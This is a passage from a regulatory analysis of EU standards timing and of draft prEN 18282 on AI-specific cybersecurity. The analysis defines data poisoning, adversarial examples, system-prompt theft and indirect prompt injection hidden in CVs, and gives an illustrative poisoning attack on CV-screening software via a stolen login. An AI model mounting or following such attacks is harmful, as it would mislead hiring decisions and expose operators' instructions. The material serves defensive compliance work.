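Even if Part 1-4 is on time, it will arrive only 42 days before the CRA's main obligations apply on 11 December 2027. The Commission can cite it only after publication. The AI Act's quality management standard, EN 18286, was cited 76 days after publication, based on the date that Digital Policy Alert gives. At that pace, the Commission would cite Part 1-4 on 14 January 2028, 34 days after the obligations start. This estimate is based on one case, and the Commission may never cite Part 1-4.

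Manufacturers of products on the CRA's lists are more likely to have standards they can use in time, because the vertical standards for those products are due almost a year before the obligations apply. For other products, Part 1-3 may be the only cited standard available, and it covers only Part II of Annex I. Kokx estimates that these other products make up more than 90% of the total.

cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) criticises the timetable. It argues that each delay leaves manufacturers less time to test products against a finished standard, prepare documentation and book an outside assessor, and that the original pace was too fast. When CEN, CENELEC and ETSI accepted the request in April 2025, they committed to delivering standards at least a year before the CRA applies. The request's own deadline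 for Part 1-4 was already too late for that.

The workload is also heavy. Kokx reported that WG 9 had 382 members and that its project teams were meeting for more than 16 hours a week in total. In September 2025, work on Part 1-4 was on hold and its target date was January 2027. By March 2026, the target date in D'Amato's schedule was October 2027.

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026) calls the delay a "limited adjustment" and attributes it to "procedural and technical complexities" that followed from the standards bodies' progress report. At a June meeting, recorded in the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), officials said the work was progressing well. They also said they were preparing a second request for products outside the important and critical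 categories, so that more manufacturers could use a presumption of conformity. The second request would address the larger problem for most AI software, but new standards are unlikely to be ready by December 2027.

### What to do while standards are missing

The Official Journal had not cited any CRA standard by 30 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The European Commission announced the publication of EN 40000-1-2 on 19 November without mentioning a citation. A manufacturer should check the Official Journal again before signing its declaration of conformity, because a citation could change its evidence and its assessment route.

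| Option | Available in early December 2026 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a cited standard | No sign of one yet | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |
| Apply a published, uncited standard | EN 40000-1-1 and 1-2 | Good evidence, but no presumption |
| Apply a draft | prEN 40000-1-3 and many vertical drafts | Weaker evidence, and the text may change |
| Argue from Annex I | Yes | An authority may dispute both the interpretation and the tests |
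| Use an outside assessor | Depends on which bodies member states have approved | Independent evidence, at extra cost and possibly with a wait |

A manufacturer can combine these options. The CV-screening company could use EN 40000-1-2 for its risk assessment and the draft of Part 1-3 for vulnerability handling. For the thirteen properties, it could choose controls from EN 18031 and explain in its technical documentation how they meet Annex I. It should record which version of each draft it used and compare that version with the final text. Mature drafts will probably change only modestly, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, but this is not guaranteed. The company would not have a presumption of conformity, but it could still assess the product itself.

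Manufacturers of class I important products, such as network management systems, are in a harder position because they can self-assess only if they use cited standards or an equivalent. IBF Solutions reports that ETSI's draft vertical standards focus on Part I of Annex I, so a manufacturer using a cited vertical standard may also need the Commission to cite Part 1-3 for vulnerability handling. That would help explain why the Commission told the expert group that Part 1-3 was strategically important.

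Manufacturers that may need a notified body should contact one early. The European Commission said that member states should have enough notified bodies by the end of 2026, and that it was suggesting ways to accredit them while standards are missing. Participants in the June meeting warned that competition for these bodies could grow, partly because manufacturers of ordinary products may also want an outside assessment. The Commission is also working out when a certificate under the EUCC, an existing EU cybersecurity certification scheme, will create a presumption of conformity with the CRA.

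An outside assessment is worth considering for an ordinary product if the manufacturer lacks security expertise or its customers want independent evidence. If the product is also high-risk AI, the manufacturer should ask whether the assessor will test the model against attacks, because a general CRA assessment may leave this out.

### Whether the standards address attacks on AI

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) require the bodies writing CRA standards to consider, where appropriate, that Annex I also applies to high-risk AI systems. In the decision itself, the Commission asks them to take account of standards work under the AI Act. The Commission does not ask in either document for tests against data poisoning, adversarial examples or any other attack specific to AI.

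The contents lists of the enquiry drafts of Parts 1-2 and 1-3 show no clause on AI. D'Amato's outline of Part 1-4 groups threats under headings such as unauthorised access, data disclosure and data tampering. Controls against tampering could protect training data that the product stores. They would do little against an adversarial example, because the attacker sends it through the same input that legitimate users use and does not alter stored data.

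ETSI's EN 304 631, the vertical standard on smart home virtual assistants, might cover prompt injection, since some of these assistants use language models. Even if it does, it would not help the manufacturer of an unrelated high-risk system show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act.

The European Commission also requires each harmonised standard to state which relevant risks it does not cover. A provider can compare this list with the attacks named in Article 15. Even if the list does not mention data poisoning, the standard may not cover it, so the provider should look for a specific control and a way to test it.

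A provider can use EN 40000-1-2 for AI attacks by adding them at the standard's threat identification step and following them through to treatment and testing. However, the standard does not specify how to test a model for a hidden trigger or how much resistance to adversarial examples is enough. The provider has to get that guidance elsewhere, and prEN 18282 is the planned European source.

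## Covering attacks specific to AI: prEN 18282 and its joint working group

prEN 18282 is the European draft standard for the attacks that the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) standards leave out. JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, is writing it to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act. A provider can already buy the draft and use it to plan its tests. It will give no presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC publish a final version and the Commission cites it.

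### History and status

The draft's scope follows Article 15(5) of the AI Act almost word for word. Genorma, a catalogue of standards projects, lists a preliminary project with nearly the same scope whose review closed on 4 March 2024, three months before the EU adopted the AI Act. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, gives 2 October 2024 as the start of the full project.

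The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for the public enquiry. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, even though CEN and CENELEC had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up JTC 21's work. ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), the Serbian catalogue entry, gives 6 July as the closing date, while Germany took public comments until 15 July.

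As of early December 2026, no public information shows how the national standards bodies voted, what changes they asked for, or whether a final vote has begun. The catalogue still shows a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. EN 18286, the AI Act's quality management standard, took nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication and another 76 days to citation. At that pace, EN 18282 would appear in early February 2027 and the Commission would cite it in the second half of April, about seven months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply. This estimate rests on one case, and a poor enquiry result would add time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets its request for the AI standards to expire on 28 February 2027, which leaves little room for delay unless the Commission extends the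 request.

### The draft as a procedure

The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) contains the contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions. A provider will need the full text for the requirements themselves, which DIN (2026) sells from €149.80. After a general clause on the cybersecurity framework, the headings set out this order of work:

| Clause | Task | Subjects in the headings |
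|---|---|---|
| 6 | Determine the relevant circumstances | Operational context, assets, deployment |
| 7 | Identify vulnerabilities specific to AI | Process, scope, links to threats and measures |
| 8 | Identify threats | Process, scope, links to vulnerabilities and measures |
| 9 | Decide which risks are relevant | Risk acceptance, link to the AI system's other risk controls |
| 10 | Select and implement measures | Five types of attack, generative AI |
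| 11 | Verify and test | Life cycle triggers, types of test, acceptance criteria |
| 12 | Document the work | Each earlier step, plus the instructions for use |

A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, and a threat is something that could exploit it. Clauses 7 and 8 both have subclauses linking vulnerabilities and threats to measures, so someone checking a provider's file should expect to trace each measure back to a particular weakness and threat. Annex D lists AI-specific assets and is the place to start for assets. It is normative, which means it forms part of the requirements, whereas the organisational controls in Annex B are only recommendations.

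Under the draft, the provider feeds the results into the risk management system that the AI Act already requires, rather than a separate one. The provider could also record them in its CRA risk assessment, since EN 40000-1-2 follows a similar order.

Clause 11 has headings for tests of poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and model exploitation, and for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. One subclause concerns assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions can determine a test's result, because someone with a copy of the model can usually craft much stronger adversarial examples than someone who sees only its answers.

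### The grid of attacks and measures

Clause 10 pairs each of the five problems named in Article 15(5) with each of the five functions named there: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Each of the 25 combinations has its own subclause, so a provider can use the clause as a checklist to find combinations it has not addressed.

"Detect" covers measures that identify an attack or an attempted one, during training or in use. In the draft, "control" means limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. In ordinary usage, preventing an attack means stopping it from succeeding, responding means reacting immediately, and resolving means removing the cause and repairing the damage.

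CEN-CENELEC also define several attacks more broadly than the AI Act does. In the draft, data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while running, such as a company's document database. Model poisoning includes direct changes to a model's parameters or training process. Unlike the Act, the draft defines "confidentiality attacks" and "model flaws". Confidentiality attacks include stealing a system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to a language model. A model flaw is a weakness in the model's design, configuration or implementation, whether or not anyone attacks it.

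The draft also defines prompt injection. Instructions hidden in a CV would be *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker puts them in a document that the system processes later. The draft has only one subclause on generative AI, 10.6, which is about a page long at most and has no headings for the five functions. A provider whose product depends on a language model should read that subclause closely before relying on the draft.

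### Example: poisoned training data in CV-screening software

The following case is an illustration, and its measures and numbers do not come from the draft.

Suppose the company that sells the CV-screening software retrains its model every month on hiring decisions that employers send back. An attacker steals one employer's login and submits false records in which graduates of a particular college are always bad hires. The model learns to rank those graduates lower.

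Under clause 6, the company would list the hiring records, the training set and the model as assets, and monthly retraining as a relevant circumstance. The vulnerability is that it trains on the records without checking them. The threat is an outsider with a stolen login. The risk is relevant because the attack could disadvantage many applicants without any recruiter noticing. The data poisoning row of clause 10 could then look like this:

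| Function | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Limit how many training records can come from one employer |
| Detect | Compare each new batch with earlier ones, and rank a fixed set of test CVs before and after retraining |
| Respond | Stop retraining, isolate the suspicious batch and return to the previous model |
| Resolve | Delete the false records, retrain, close the compromised account and re-rank affected applicants |
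| Control | Have a person review any update that moves a group's shortlisting rate sharply |

To test this, the company takes a copy of its 100,000 training records and replaces 1,000 of them with false ones. It decides in advance that the shortlisting rate for the targeted graduates may fall by at most 2 percentage points. Its test set contains 500 CVs from the college. The clean model shortlists 100 of them (20%) and the poisoned model 80 (16%). The rate falls by 4 percentage points, so the system fails.

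The company then limits each employer to 200 records in the training set and repeats the test with 200 false records. The new model shortlists 97 graduates (19.4%), a fall of 0.6 percentage points, and passes. The company should train each version several times, because random variation between training runs could produce differences of this size. It should also test the model against an attacker who controls several accounts, since the limit applies to each employer separately.

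The documentation would include the 2-point limit, the reason for it, both results, and the change that caused the difference between them. The instructions for use could tell employers how to report a sudden change in rankings.

### Where the draft meets the Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA covers the stolen login in this example, since it requires protection from unauthorised access. prEN 18282 covers only risks specific to AI, and its introduction leaves conventional cybersecurity, such as the security of servers and accounts, to other standards. In principle the two sets of standards complement each other well, because CRA controls make it harder to submit false records and prEN 18282 deals with those that get through.

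But the draft does not require a provider to use both. It lists no normative references, which are other standards that a user must apply to comply. A provider could follow prEN 18282 and still have a weak login system. Annex A has a heading on interaction with other standards and Annex C lists related ones, but both annexes are informative, which means they add no requirements.

The draft's clearest link to the CRA is its definition of cybersecurity risk, which it adapts from the CRA's definition: the potential loss or disruption from an incident, measured by its size and probability. For "risk" in general, the draft uses the AI Act's definition, which combines the probability and severity of harm. The draft includes a note that the CRA and other laws define risk slightly differently.

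This difference could change the outcome for the CV-screening company. The poisoned model causes employers little loss or disruption, since the software keeps running, but it harms applicants. Another note in the draft links cybersecurity risk to harm to "an organization". A provider that scored risks only by harm to organizations might dismiss an attack that the AI Act treats as serious. The drafters probably did not intend this result, since the introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The safe course is to record harm to organizations and harm to people for every risk. JTC 21 may also have to revise the note, because the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the quality management standard partly over its different concept of risk.

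The draft's only legal annex, Annex ZA, covers the AI Act. If the Commission cites the final standard, a provider that follows it will have a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 15(5) of the AI Act that the annex covers, but not with Annex I of the CRA.

Even the presumption for Article 15(5) may be partial. The article's general duty to resist attacks also covers an attacker who changes the rankings through a stolen administrator account, which prEN 18282 cannot cover because it excludes conventional cybersecurity. According to its introduction, providers are expected to use prEN 18282 with other harmonised AI Act standards, but only one of the ten subjects on the Commission's list for those standards is cybersecurity, and prEN 18282 is meant to cover it.

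A provider using Article 12 of the CRA could fill this gap with its CRA evidence on conventional attacks. It would still want prEN 18282 for condition (c), which requires it to demonstrate in its declaration the level of protection set by Article 15 of the AI Act. The draft covers training data, which may lie outside the CRA's definition of the product, and its grid matches the list of attacks in Article 15(5), so an authority can easily compare the two. Article 12 does not specify whether a presumption of conformity under the AI Act carries over to condition (c), but an authority would struggle to argue that a system presumed to meet Article 15(5) on data poisoning lacks the required protection against it.

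### Working Group 5 and its link to the cybersecurity committee

JTC 21's Working Group 5 (WG 5), "Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems", is drafting prEN 18282. The group's task, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue page *WG 5*, is to explore how to meet the specific cybersecurity needs of AI systems and develop the relevant standards. The page gives no founding date, but WG 5 must have been set up between June 2021, when JTC 21 was created, and May 2026, the date of the draft, whose foreword names the group.

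The word "joint" suggests that JTC 13, the committee for cybersecurity and data protection, takes part. The subject needs both committees' expertise, and JTC 13's Working Group 9 is writing the EN 40000 series. But the title page and foreword of prEN 18282 list only JTC 21. They do not show whether JTC 13 appoints experts to WG 5 or only has a liaison, through which committees exchange drafts and comments. The national standards bodies, rather than either committee, have the final vote on the draft. They also vote on the CRA standards, so they can object if the two sets conflict. A provider that wants to know who represents JTC 13 can ask its national body.

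The Commission's requests call for coordination but don't mention WG 5. *Cybersecurity for AI Systems*, a page from the European standards project StandICT.eu, reports that the original AI request required the drafters to take due account of Annex I of the proposed CRA. The request also called for solutions to attacks on the underlying ICT infrastructure, which prEN 18282 now leaves to other standards. The Commission replaced that request in June 2025 to reflect the final AI Act, so the old wording shows what the Commission originally wanted, but it may not assess the standard against that wording.

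The 2025 AI request calls for consistent standards and specifically mentions consistency with those for products under the laws in Annex I of the AI Act, which do not include the CRA. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks the drafters of CRA standards to take account of the AI work, but its specific call for coordination between committees concerns the vertical standards. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request to European Standards Organisations in support of Union policy* (2024) had also asked the standards bodies to ensure "overall coordination", a phrase missing from the corresponding recital of the final decision.

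WG 5 adapted the CRA's definition of cybersecurity risk and avoided writing a second set of rules for conventional security. This is some evidence that the coordination works, although a group could have done both by reading the CRA, without meeting JTC 13.

There is little evidence of closer cooperation. The CRA standards have their own vocabulary, which was available in draft as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 40000-1-1* before its publication in November 2026. None of the definitions in the free sample of prEN 18282 cites this vocabulary. Terms such as "attack" and "incident" come from ISO/IEC 27000, and others from a draft international standard on AI security, ISO/IEC 27090. The enquiry drafts of EN 40000-1-2 and 1-3 have no clause on AI. When the European Commission replied to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, seven of its officials were observing JTC 21. Only one came from its cybersecurity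 policy unit, and the Commission described that official as less actively involved.

These gaps do not show that the two sets conflict. WG 5 could not have cited the CRA vocabulary as a finished standard in May, but it can now. If the definitions in the final EN 18282 still do not refer to EN 40000, providers will have to reconcile the two sets themselves.

### Criticisms of the draft and the drafting process

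Principle 3 in the draft's introduction allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in the technical documentation. A provider could abuse this to avoid expensive tests, and the principle does not explain what counts as reasonable. However, a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date, and some attacks on AI have no reliable defence yet. The written justification also gives an authority something to challenge. It is unclear whether a provider that substitutes its own measure would keep the presumption of conformity for that attack. Until the Commission settles this, the provider should treat the substitute as ordinary evidence and test it at least as thoroughly as the measure it replaces.

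The draft may also be too general. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but the subclause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page. The 25 subclauses on measures average about half a page each. That leaves little room for numerical limits suited to different systems.

A single limit would not make sense for both a CV ranker and a module that prevents fires. A standard can still be objective if it requires the provider to set its limit in advance and run a test that others can repeat. The Commission plans to check for this, using criteria that include reproducible tests and requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its February 2025 review of all the AI drafts found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together. WG 5 had 15 months to fix any such problems before the enquiry, but a provider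 should still expect to choose and defend its own limits.

Outsiders also have trouble following the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process for AI standards was not transparent and that large companies dominated it.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that anyone can comment during the public enquiry and that the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check them. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman still identified public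 access to meeting agendas, minutes and membership as an open issue.

On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press these bodies for more transparency and suggested how (decision summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The inquiry concerned the AI standards as a whole, but the same confidentiality rules make it difficult to establish what JTC 13 contributes to WG 5 and prevent outsiders from seeing how the group handles the comments it received on prEN 18282.
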